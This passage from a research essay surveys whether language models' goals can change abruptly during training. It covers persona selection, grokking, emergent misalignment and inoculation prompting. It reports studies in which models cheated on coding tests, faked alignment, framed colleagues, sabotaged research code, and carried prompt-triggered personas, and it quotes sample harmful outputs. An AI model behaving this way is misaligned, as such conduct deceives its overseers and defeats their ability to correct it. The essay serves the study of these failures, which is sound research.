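where *b* is the starting point, *N* is the number of examples and γ is the strength of the evidence. The remaining term, α, measures how far the examples fall short of independence, and is zero when each counts in full. Predictions from a slightly fuller version, which also covered direct changes to the network's activity, correlated at 0.98 with the model's behavior on data that had played no part in fitting it.

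If α were one half in the example above (a value chosen only for illustration), the odds would be even after about 635 examples, and the rise from 10% to 90% would take about 1,200, a fifth of the 6,000-example run. Someone testing every 500 examples would see the change in progress. The persona selection model therefore allows either a jump or a slow drift, depending on how much each new example adds to the ones before it.

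Bigelow and colleagues changed prompts and internal activity, not parameters, so it is uncertain whether fine-tuning adds up evidence in the same way. If it does, a varied set of bad examples should have more effect than a uniform set of the same size. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found this in one mid-sized model. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects produced more broad misbehavior than Nadaf could explain by variety alone or by adding together the effects of training on each subject. Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to treat fine-tuning as only this kind of updating. Fine-tuning can also do damage that a change in the odds of each character would not cause. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning partly breaks a model's ability to represent different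 characters, as well as favoring the wrong ones.

### Whether anything lies behind the character

Marks and colleagues are confident that the Assistant explains an important part of what AI assistants do, but not that it explains everything. They leave open whether post-training also gives the network goals of its own, and use two pictures to illustrate the most extreme answers.

In the first view, the network is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, and the Assistant is a mask it wears for its own inscrutable reasons. The network could distort the Assistant's behavior or drop the mask. In the second view, the network is like a computer's operating system, and the Assistant is like a person in a simulation running on it. Any goals belong to the characters, not the operating system.

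Their evidence is inconclusive. Outside the format of a conversation, post-trained models mostly write the same sort of text as base models, with no sign of a hidden agent. But in one experiment, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. If it landed heads, the Assistant would solve a puzzle about dice, and if it landed tails, the Assistant would help poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message, not reply to it, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Perhaps the network itself had acquired preferences, or perhaps the Assistant's preferences had influenced everything it wrote.

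Networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go pursue victory very effectively without any human characters to draw on, so reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior on its own. But a network that can already simulate purposeful people can satisfy its trainers more easily by adapting one of those characters. Marks and colleagues compare this to evolution, which made a variety of vertebrate limbs by modifying the same set of bones.

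If the network is an operating system, it has no goals of its own to reorganize. The Assistant could still change or give way to another character, and its new aims would be ones that characters in human writing have, such as revenge, power or a cause. Safety tests that examined the character would therefore be testing the right thing. If the network is a shoggoth, its goals could reorganize while the Assistant stayed as polite as before, and neither real converts nor stories about them would help anyone predict when. A dramatic change in the Assistant wouldn't prove that the shoggoth's goals had changed either, since it might only be playing a different character.

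Between these extremes, Marks and colleagues imagine a simple mechanism that chooses which character the model plays. Suppose developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, and it learns to switch personalities whenever the user seems bored. The switching would serve engagement even if none of the personalities had that goal. This would be a limited kind of unified goal, and it has no obvious equivalent in converts, who know what their new life is for and can usually explain it.

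### Models that outgrow the text

Bostock (2026), in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, accepts the persona selection model as roughly true of current systems but argues that it will fail for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Superintelligences appear in the training text only in fiction, so a network would have to guess how a superintelligent Claude would behave. Reinforcement learning would also develop the character unnaturally. Bostock compares it to making someone solve endless programming and mathematics problems while giving them heroin and electric shocks, and doubts that the result would share the values of a person who had matured in a way they endorsed.

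In the replies, one reader pointed out that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no superhuman role models either. Another denied that the model would suddenly discover it was superintelligent and have to invent a new character. The motives that training had strengthened all along would mostly persist. A model that was only superficially virtuous might still turn on people once it realized how powerful it had become. This would look just like a sudden conversion to anyone who had trusted it, but the model's values would have been bad from the start, and only its behavior would have changed abruptly.

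A third participant compared a more capable model to a believer who thinks that goodness means serving God, then loses the faith and realizes that the real motive had always been concern for conscious beings. Similarly, a model might work out that it had never really been the character it was playing, and act on whatever had been driving its behavior. That would be a kind of reorganization, but it requires the network to have motives apart from the character's, and the shoggoth and operating-system pictures leave that in dispute.

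*Taking the Training Wheels Off* raises a related doubt about good characters, suggesting that Atticus Finch, the upright lawyer in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, might make a bad god. One reader suggested extending his values and way of reasoning to new situations instead of copying his actions, but the author remained pessimistic about that as a long-term plan.

The persona selection model might fail under heavier training, well before superintelligence. *how does reinforcement learning affect models* describes a hypothetical network that has learned to predict rude Larry, careful Bob and helpful Alice. Training it to imitate good answers makes it more like Bob and Alice. But strong reinforcement learning rewards whatever works, and it can make a model's written reasoning harder for people to read, which would be odd if training only selected among human characters.

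Marks and colleagues take the point seriously, but they had not found their model any less useful during 2025, when developers greatly increased the amount of post-training. New abilities alone do not contradict the model. No human in the training text knows the format in which Claude calls software tools, but the network can represent the Assistant as knowing it. Some researchers expect a third outcome, in which heavy training gradually distorts the Assistant until it resembles no character anyone has written about. Its goals might then change a great deal without any sudden break, and stories about converts would become less and less useful for predicting what it would do. Nobody has yet established how much reinforcement learning that would take.

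## Whether sudden changes in training are sudden inside the network

A network's answers can change abruptly after its inner workings have been changing steadily for a long time. The standard example is grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022. They trained small networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so that 9 plus 5 makes 2. A network soon answered every training problem correctly but did little better than chance on unseen problems. Its accuracy on unseen problems stayed low through much more training, then rose sharply.

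In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out what had been happening during the plateau, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the mechanisms inside networks. Nanda and colleagues found that the finished networks added numbers using trigonometric identities, which let them go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how much of this mechanism each one contained. The mechanism had grown gradually throughout the plateau, while the networks still relied on memorized answers. Accuracy jumped when the general method was complete, and training then removed the remaining memorization.

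Nanda and colleagues had to understand the finished mechanism before they could look for early signs of it. Barez and colleagues point out that nearly all evidence for such signs is retrospective in this way. Someone looking for a half-formed goal in a language model would have no finished goal to compare it with.

### Progress that the loss conceals

Grokking experiments usually show a network the same small set of problems many times. Large language models are not pretrained this way, and nobody has shown that the experiments' quantitative results carry over to them. But hidden progress also occurs in networks that see each problem only once and so cannot memorize.

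Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the type of network used in current language models. It received 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then give the sum of each neighboring pair, wrapping around at 17. Every training step used 256 new sequences. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, stayed almost flat for a while and then fell suddenly. During the plateau, the network could already copy the first number, but it tended to repeat itself in the rest of its answer.

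Gopalani and Hu also measured the network's attention, meaning how much weight it gave to each earlier number when producing the next one. Because they knew which numbers mattered for this task, they could track the share of attention going to those numbers. It rose from near zero to about 0.8 over the run, and much of the rise came between steps 50 and 150, when the loss was barely moving. To test whether attention was the bottleneck, they multiplied the weight on the correct numbers by ten from the start of training, and the network learned sooner. When they reduced that weight, the plateau lasted longer. They found the same repetitiveness early in pretraining in two families of language models, Pythia and OLMo, but did not show that those models were making the same kind of hidden progress.

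In a broader experiment, reported in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten textbook problems, including binary addition and finding the shortest path through a network of points. They looked inside the transformers for the intermediate results that a standard algorithm would compute. In binary addition, one such result is the carried digit. They trained a simple detector, called a linear probe, to read the carry from the transformer's internal activity, and it could do this before the loss fell, at least for the early digits of the answer. Naidu and colleagues call information that appears at this stage a quiet feature.

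A detector can pick up information that a network never uses, so Naidu and colleagues also erased the carry from networks that had mastered 16-digit binary addition. The loss rose from less than a billionth to about 0.03, while erasing a random direction of activity made almost no difference. Erasing another quiet feature, one of the digits to be added, had no effect on 16-digit problems but badly hurt performance on 32-digit ones. Many of the quiet features also faded after the sudden improvement, perhaps because the networks now represented the same information in other ways.

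A smooth loss curve can also hide sudden changes. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) trained a small transformer to add three-digit numbers. They split the change in loss on each example into parts, one for each of several directions of parameter movement, and grouped examples whose losses fell together along the same direction. One group consisted almost entirely of sums that required carrying. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves did not separate these sums from the rest. About 36% of the groups the new method found showed a breakthrough after the overall loss had leveled off. A 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia showed similar breakthroughs on particular grammatical constructions, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and heavy computation,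 and Kangaslahti and colleagues have tried it only on small models.

Some jumps come from how researchers measure performance. Suppose a model must produce a ten-digit answer and its chance of getting each digit right, independently of the others, rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting the whole answer right then rises from 11% to 60%. A safety test that records only whether a model completed a sabotage could likewise make a steady trend look like a jump. But Barez and colleagues cite several jumps that also appear in continuous measures and in the network's internal activity.

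A network's performance can show a real jump without a sudden change in any one part. Transformers contain components called induction heads, which continue repeated patterns. For example, they help the model predict "C" after "A B C A B". In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, and the models abruptly became much better at using earlier text. In later controlled experiments, many heads developed this behavior gradually, and their combined effect produced the sharp improvement.

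An abrupt change in what a model does is poor evidence that everything inside it changed at once. Even when hidden progress is gradual, the transition can still be harmful or hard to foresee. These experiments concern skills rather than goals. A network that learns to carry digits has become better at producing the answers that training already rewarded.

### How quickly stated opinions change

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of changing values in language models, examines the opinions that models state. The researchers followed four base models through post-training: Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned the models on one of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between people and an earlier chatbot, mostly about subjects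 the users chose. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 synthetic examples of instructions and answers.

At each checkpoint, Bhatia and colleagues asked the model 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, climate change and the death penalty. They drew the questions from prompts written by people in 75 countries. The model answered each question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. The model's score for a stance on a topic is the average probability of that stance, *v*.

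Two formulas describe how the score changes. Drift magnitude is the difference between the scores at the start, *t*, and the end, *t*′, of a training stage:

*M* = *v*(*t*′) − *v*(*t*).

Drift time is the fraction of the stage that passes before the score comes close to its highest or lowest point:

η = *k* ÷ *K*,

where *K* is the total number of steps and *k* is the number needed to come within the 95% confidence interval of that extreme. A drift time of 0.5 means that the score got there halfway through.

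When the smaller Llama model was fine-tuned on WildChat, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, that probability changed by only 0.01, while its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These differences match the training data, since about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were refusals to take a side, which were typical of the chatbot that wrote them. Much of the model's new neutrality may therefore have come from learning to decline to answer.

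The figure of 0.09 is also less precise than it looks. Three passes through WildChat in batches of 128 take about 6,000 steps, and Bhatia and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500. The model had reached its new level by roughly the first checkpoint, so the change could have taken 500 steps or 50. Drift time also depends on more than speed. A wide confidence interval can shorten it, because the model reaches a wide interval more easily, and a tiny change can have as short a drift time as a large one.

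Preference optimization, which came next, usually changed these stances less. Bhatia and colleagues tested three training methods (PPO, DPO and SimPO) on two standard datasets. They describe the effect as minimal, which is a little too strong, since SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 0.27 on one of the datasets. The effect was usually small because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in style and seldom in opinion.

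Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When training favored the supportive answers, DPO raised the smaller Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. When they reversed the preferences, its opposition rose by 0.46. PPO, which penalizes a model for moving far from its starting point, left support almost unchanged in both cases. The large shifts under DPO had drift times of 0.45 and 0.56, meaning they took about half of the training stage. The same model could change its stated opinions within the first tenth of one stage or take about half of another, depending on the data and the method.

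None of this shows a change of goal. A model that supports immigration in its answers may do nothing to promote it when writing software or managing a calendar. GPT-5.6 rejected shortcuts in written dilemmas and then cheated on coding tests, which shows that stated opinions can be a poor guide to conduct. To find a change of goal, Bhatia and colleagues would have had to give their models ways to act on those opinions, block some of those ways, and see whether the models found others.

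### What would reward a unified goal

The sudden gains in addition and pattern-copying all made the networks better at what training rewarded. It is less obvious how unifying a network's aims would increase its reward. Suppose a model cheats on coding tests and flatters its users because training rewarded both. If it developed a general goal of getting high scores, with cheating and flattery as two means to it, it would behave as before on familiar tasks and earn the same reward. The new goal would earn more reward only in unfamiliar situations where neither habit worked but a model pursuing high scores could find a third method. Training on a large and constantly changing set of tasks would produce more of these situations than training on a narrow set.

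Research on goal misgeneralization, in which a network learns the wrong goal because pursuing it earned nearly the same reward in training as pursuing the intended one, supports this reasoning. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says this requires training tasks varied enough to teach robust abilities, and a proxy goal that coincides with the intended goal during training but diverges from it elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) adds that a proxy can survive when situations that would expose the difference are rare in training, because a network pursuing the proxy then loses so little reward that training does little to correct it.

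Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, make this idea mathematical. Their theory concerns an idealized learner choosing between two policies, meaning two ways of acting. One policy is simple but earns less, and the other is more complex but earns more. The learner favors the simple policy until it has seen about *n*\* episodes, where

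*n*\* ÷ log *n*\* = δλ ÷ δG.

Here δλ is the extra complexity of the better policy, and δG is the reward per episode that the simpler one forgoes. (The complexity measure comes from the geometry of the parameters: a policy counts as simpler if more of the nearby parameter settings do almost as well.)

Suppose, for illustration, that δλ is 20 and δG is 0.1. The switch comes after about 1,460 episodes, and the learner's probability for the better policy rises from 10% to 90% in about 50 episodes. If δG is 0.01, perhaps because the situations that distinguish the two policies are ten times rarer, the switch comes much later, after about 20,000 episodes, but is still abrupt, taking about 490 episodes. If δG is zero, the learner never switches to the more complex policy.

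A unified goal that brought no extra reward would therefore have to be simpler than the dispositions it replaced, as Ngo expects it to be. But in the idealized theory, a simpler policy that earns the same reward is preferable from the start, so there is no later point at which it suddenly becomes preferable. In real training, however, a network may find the complicated solution first because it is easier to reach.

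Grokking is the best precedent for Ngo's view. One general method replaces many memorized answers, even though the network already answers its training problems correctly. According to one well-supported explanation, the general method is more efficient, and weight decay, a common training setting that pushes parameters towards smaller values, favors efficient solutions. If something similar happened to a model's aims, a single goal could replace many dispositions without increasing reward in training. The main weakness of the analogy is that a unified goal might lead to behavior quite different from that of the old dispositions, whereas a rule for adding numbers gives the same answers as the memorized ones it replaces. Training would penalize the difference in behavior wherever it appeared.

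### A mouse that learns to find the cheese

Elliott and colleagues tested their theory on a task closer to pursuing a goal. Their network controlled a mouse on an open 11-by-11 grid and earned a larger reward the sooner the mouse reached a piece of cheese. In one run, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the episodes and could be anywhere in the rest.

At first the mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it still headed for the top-left region but passed through the cheese if it could do so on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese from any square. Each behavior lasted for a long stretch of training, and the changes between them were rapid. The estimated complexity of the network's policy also rose rapidly at each change, whereas the hidden progress in the addition experiments was gradual. However, complexity is a much coarser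 measure than the growth of a known mechanism.

It is doubtful that the mouse gave up one goal, reaching the corner, for another, reaching the cheese. Pursuing a goal also means adjusting to obstacles, and the grid had no inner walls, so the mouse never had to find another route. The final policy works for every position of the mouse and the cheese, but a set of well-learned directions would have produced the same behavior. The network was also learning just what its trainers rewarded, and reaching the cheese did not become the common aim of previously unrelated activities.

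After the mouse learned to go straight to the cheese, the estimated complexity of its policy fell in every run while its behavior hardly changed. This decline was gradual, and it is the part of the experiment most like simplification without extra reward.

No experiment in this line of research has shown an abrupt goal reorganization resembling conversion. A convincing experiment would start with a model that had at least two separate dispositions, such as cheating and flattery, and save checkpoints at short intervals. At each checkpoint, researchers would change what the model had to do to reach the outcome that both dispositions are suspected of serving. If cheating and flattery began to change together from some checkpoint on, and the model also found new means when both stopped working, a goal would be a much better explanation than two habits. The timing of emergent misalignment, which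 can look like an example of such a reorganization, cannot settle whether a new persona brings the network a new goal.

### Sudden and gradual converts

Research on people studies changes that affect much more of a person's life than those studied in networks, but it measures their timing far less well. Zinnbauer and Pargament gave converts, gradual changers and unchanged students questionnaires on stress, self-esteem and spiritual experiences such as feeling close to God. Those who had changed described themselves as they remembered being six months before the change and as they were now.

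| | Converts | Gradual changers | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Perceived stress beforehand | 32.0 | 31.3 | 26.8 |
| Low self-esteem, before and after | 15.3 → 9.7 | 14.8 → 9.6 | 12.7 → 11.8 |
| Spiritual experience, before and after | 19.4 → 24.6 | 18.2 → 22.7 | 19.6 → 19.4 |
| Life transformation | 48.2 | 45.0 | Not compared |

Converts and gradual changers reported similar stress beforehand and improved by similar amounts. They differed significantly only in how far they thought their lives had been transformed, and that difference was about three points on a scale from 8 to 56. One of the eight questions behind that score asked about changed goals in life, but Zinnbauer and Pargament did not report it separately. With 40 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed modest differences.

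The converts and the gradual group may not have differed in how quickly they changed. Zinnbauer and Pargament sorted students by whether they said they had had a conversion in the past two years, and never asked how long the change had taken. In interviews, one convert described "a big accumulation of things", while a student in the gradual group said that his change "just happened suddenly" after a friend's death. Another convert was frightened by the Book of Revelation, spoke to a minister the next day and accepted Christ that day.

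Testing people before they convert would avoid relying on converts' retelling of their past, but a change in a person can also change the standard they judge themselves by. Zinnbauer and Pargament give the example of an executive who rates herself an average leader, then takes a course on what good leadership involves and realizes she was below average. If she improves and rates herself average again, comparing the two ratings will show no improvement. Researchers who study models can avoid this problem by giving every checkpoint the same external test, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

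The students' similar outcomes are consistent with fast and slow religious change having much the same results. They give little reason to treat sudden conversion as a distinct process, but they cannot show whether a visible conversion follows hidden gradual progress, as grokking does. The stress that both groups remembered might have been part of that hidden progress, or only a reason to seek change.

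### Choosing a clock

Whether a change counts as sudden depends on how one measures its length. The Llama model had moved towards neutrality on immigration by about the first checkpoint, which gives a rough upper limit on the length of that change by several measures.

| Clock | Time until the change was visible |
|---|---|
| Training steps | About 500 |
| Training examples | About 64,000 |
| Share of supervised fine-tuning | About 9% |
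| Tokens, compared with Olmo 3's pretraining | Less than 0.003% |
| Human reading time | Nearly two years |

The last row assumes someone who reads one conversation every five minutes for eight hours a day. The model's change involved more experience than many human conversions do, so it was slower by that measure, but it was almost instantaneous relative to everything the model had learned from.

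The calendar time a network takes to change during training depends heavily on the hardware. At the average pace of Olmo 3's pretraining, the 2.5 billion tokens over which induction heads formed would take about half an hour. With fewer chips it would take longer, but the learning itself would be the same. A human convert can't compress three months of meetings and arguments into an afternoon, so calendar time is a better measure of how sudden a change is in a person than in a network.

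Measuring a change as a share of the whole run has a different problem, because the share depends on how long training continues afterwards. A change that takes 500 steps is 10% of a run that stops at 5,000 and 1% of one that continues to 50,000. A similar problem arises with people. Three months is 1.3% of a 19-year-old's life so far and 0.4% of a 60-year-old's, but a conversion of that length is not three times as sudden in the older person.

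A late and fairly slow change can look sudden because of the graph's axis. Researchers often plot training on a logarithmic scale, which gives as much room to steps 10 to 100 as to steps 10,000 to 100,000. A change between steps 90,000 and 100,000 takes up a tenth of an ordinary axis but less than a hundredth of a logarithmic one that starts at step 1. However, Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, reported a transition that was visible on an ordinary axis, when a tiny model trained on Shakespeare moved from fragments to coherent words early in training.

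The number of relevant experiences is probably the most informative measure of time for comparing how people and networks change, though nobody has a good way to count those experiences for a convert. Deciding how often to test a model is easier, because the interval between tests only needs to be shorter than the time the change takes, and any unit works if it is used for both.

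## Whether a change of persona is a change of goals

Emergent misalignment is the closest thing to a sudden conversion that researchers have produced in a language model. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a request for help with Python by supplying code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. In conversations unrelated to programming, the model then sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts, although none of the training examples had shown it doing so.

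Most of the model's answers were still normal. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to eight questions, and 6% of the time to 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had chosen in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers chose the eight questions afterwards because the answers were interesting, so 6% is the better measure of how the model usually behaved.

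*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes two control experiments from the original study. Fine-tuning caused no broad misalignment when the answers to the same requests were secure, or when the answers were insecure but the users had asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. The insecure code was the same as in the original experiment, so the code alone cannot explain the broad misalignment. Secretly planting a flaw in someone's program suggests malice, but giving a teacher the flawed example they requested suggests only that the assistant does what people ask.

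### A character the network already had

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car advice suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

To find out what had changed inside the model, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity on pretraining text and looked for features that had become more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. Of the 2.1 million features, they identified ten that strongly controlled misalignment. The most effective one responds to quotations from morally dubious characters,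 and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for bad answers. A reward is a single number, which carries far less information than an example answer, so they suspect the training drew on something the network already represented. In its private reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona".

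Nadaf tested the idea of an existing character more directly, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The model read the same answer twice, once after a description of a reckless speaker and once after a description of a careful one. Since the wording of the answer was identical, any difference in internal activity reflected who was supposed to be speaking. The differences had much in common across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf treated the common part as a persona subspace, a small set of directions in the network's activity, and defined it before fine-tuning any model on bad advice.

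After fine-tuning on bad advice, the model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the model's activity throughout fine-tuning, the rate was 0%, while removing a random subspace of the same size left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona subspace to a model that had not been fine-tuned on the advice raised its rate from 0% to as much as 45.4%.

The removal had a serious side effect. It stopped the model from learning to give bad advice even on the subject it was being trained on. A reckless adviser may be one form of the general bad character, in which case blocking the character would also block learning to give bad advice. But the removal may instead have left the model unable to represent any bad character, and Nadaf did not run the test that would distinguish these explanations. Removing the subspace after fine-tuning instead of during it eliminated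 about a third of the misalignment.

Both studies are better evidence for a persona shift than for a new goal. Fine-tuning mostly seems to make a network play a kind of character it could already represent, as the persona selection model predicts.

The new character is also less coherent than a convert. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente had GPT-4o play 100 people, each answering 30 questions about morality ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. Before fine-tuning, 19% of its answers were 0 or 5, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. A convert might also see moral questions in black and white, but would probably give the same answer each time. After training on insecure code, the model's ten answers to the same question as the same person spanned at least four points in 109 of 3,000 cases. That happened twice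 after training on secure code and never in the original model.

General confusion does not explain the inconsistency, since the same model looked up a number in a table 300 times without a mistake. Training on insecure code seems to have damaged the model's ability to keep a character steady, whereas a reorganization of goals should make behavior more consistent.

### How easily the change reverses

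Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples completely suppressed the misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. The change looks shallow if such a small correction is enough to suppress it. Human converts sometimes leave their movements too, but seldom after a few minutes of ordinary conversation.

Some of this ease may come from the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model recovered within 40 safe examples, and the second round of risky advice didn't seem to misalign it again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

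They also looked for a sign of abrupt change that earlier researchers had reported, a sudden turn in the direction training moves the model's parameters. It appeared about 200 steps into the first round of training on risky advice but not in later rounds, so it is not a reliable sign of a change in behavior.

Misalignment can also persist on prompts that a standard test doesn't include. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, 22% were misaligned. Training on insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations reduced the rate with the Python prompt to 0.41%, which was still about ten times the rate without it.

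In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes that included poison, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered normally when a user complained of being bored on a road trip, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 9% of its answers were misaligned, including answers unrelated to food. We would not call a person converted if their new faith appeared only when a particular subject came up.

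### What an act implies

If a model learns from what an act implies about the assistant, changing that implication should change what the model learns. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method in *Inoculation Prompting*. They add to each training example an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, and remove the instruction when they test the model.

In their simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues used correct answers to math problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but often still used capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction made the Spanish unsurprising, so training put less pressure on the model to change how it behaves in general.

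The method also worked on insecure code. When every training example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model still learned to write insecure code, but it became much less misaligned on other subjects. An instruction that only described the model as writing code for users did not have this effect. The educational control in the original study probably worked for the same reason: the prompt accounted for the insecure code, so the code did not imply that the assistant was malicious in general.

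Inoculation can leave the unwanted character easy to trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, and inoculated it with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. In most training runs, the model then rarely or never gave its name as Hitler unless a prompt triggered it. Repeating the training instruction made it do so almost every time. In some of the models, the opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, had the same effect. The character seems to have become tied to the wording of the prompt, which is odd for something with a goal of its own.

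### When the change appears

Two studies of when emergent misalignment appears have compatible results because they measured different things. Schreiber and Goldstein found that it appears after a model has learned most of its task, whereas Nadaf found a sign of it at the first step of training.

Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models from four families, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. They asked the models to complete 240 sentences, including one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal. The secure-code copy of one model wrote that it would end the friendship, while the insecure-code copy described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting them.

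Schreiber and Goldstein trained each of 12 models twice. Only two models became misaligned in both runs, and three more did in one. The two that became misaligned both times each had more than 200 billion parameters, and larger models tended to show larger effects. In the runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the task at the last checkpoint with no detectable misalignment.

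Nadaf measured a preference between two prepared answers to the same question, one harmful and one harmless:

*M* = log *p*(harmful answer) − log *p*(harmless answer),

where *p* is the probability that the model gives to an answer. From the network's parameters, Nadaf could calculate how the very first training step would tend to move *M*. Insecure code pushed it towards the harmful answer more strongly than the same code in an educational setting did, in 69% of 75 groups of questions.

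The difference was small, about 7% of the push the two versions shared. A first step on harmless conversation pushed in the same direction, and by one measure harder than insecure code did, so only the comparison between identical pieces of code is informative. When Nadaf had the models write their own answers after 375 steps, the insecure versions were no more misaligned than the educational ones. The first step shows which way training pushes the model, but the model has not yet adopted the character.

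A made-up example shows how both results can come from one gradual process. Suppose that a harmful completion starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that each training step doubles it. A direct calculation can detect the change after one step. But Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 completions from each model, and a sample of that size would contain, on average, 0.14 harmful completions after one step, about 18 after eight, and about 74 after ten. The misalignment would seem to arrive late and suddenly, even though the probability had doubled at every step.

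| What researchers measured | Model and training | First sign |
|---|---|---|
| Push of one training step on prepared answers | Qwen, 14 billion parameters, insecure code | Step 1 |
| Written completions | DeepSeek-V3.1, insecure code | After step 8 of 40, with 93% or more of the task learned |
| Written completions | Qwen3-235B, insecure code | After step 12 or 24 of 40, with 75% or 97% learned |
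| Written completions | 12 models, bad medical advice | With 39% of the task learned, on average |

"Late" in Schreiber and Goldstein's results means late in learning the task. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a fifth of the way through training at its last clean checkpoint, after only about 1,000 examples. Training on bad medical advice produced misalignment much earlier, and in all 12 models. However, several of the test sentences concern harm and safety, and a model that has learned to endanger patients will do badly on those even if what it learned has hardly generalized.

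Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the training loss instead of the number of training steps. In most cases misalignment rose steadily as the loss fell, with some fluctuation. Because the loss sometimes falls quickly and then levels off, misalignment can still seem to rise abruptly when plotted against steps. These measurements can be explained without a sudden change in the network, though they don't rule one out.

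### Learning to cheat

Ordinary post-training includes tests that a model can pass by cheating, which is called reward hacking. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding environments from the development of Claude.

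According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's scores rose sharply on every test of misalignment exactly when it learned to cheat. It cooperated with hackers and framed colleagues in test scenarios, though nobody had trained it to do either. When asked a simple question such as "What are your goals?", it pretended to be aligned in half of its responses, giving a friendly answer while its private reasoning described something else. When it worked on the study's own code, it tried to sabotage the research in 12% of cases.

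The timing makes this the best machine example of an abrupt and broad change under something like normal training. But the abruptness may come from the cheating. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trick only when the model tries it, so the trick spreads slowly at first, then faster as the model tries it more often and gets more reward. If each rewarded cheat also makes a dishonest character a little more likely, misalignment will rise sharply when cheating does, without any separate reorganization of goals.

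A replication in *Shallow Beliefs* fits this explanation. Jose and Stastny trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. In runs where the model discovered a cheat, it came to cheat almost all the time over 24 training steps, and its misalignment rose along with the cheating. Misalignment did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

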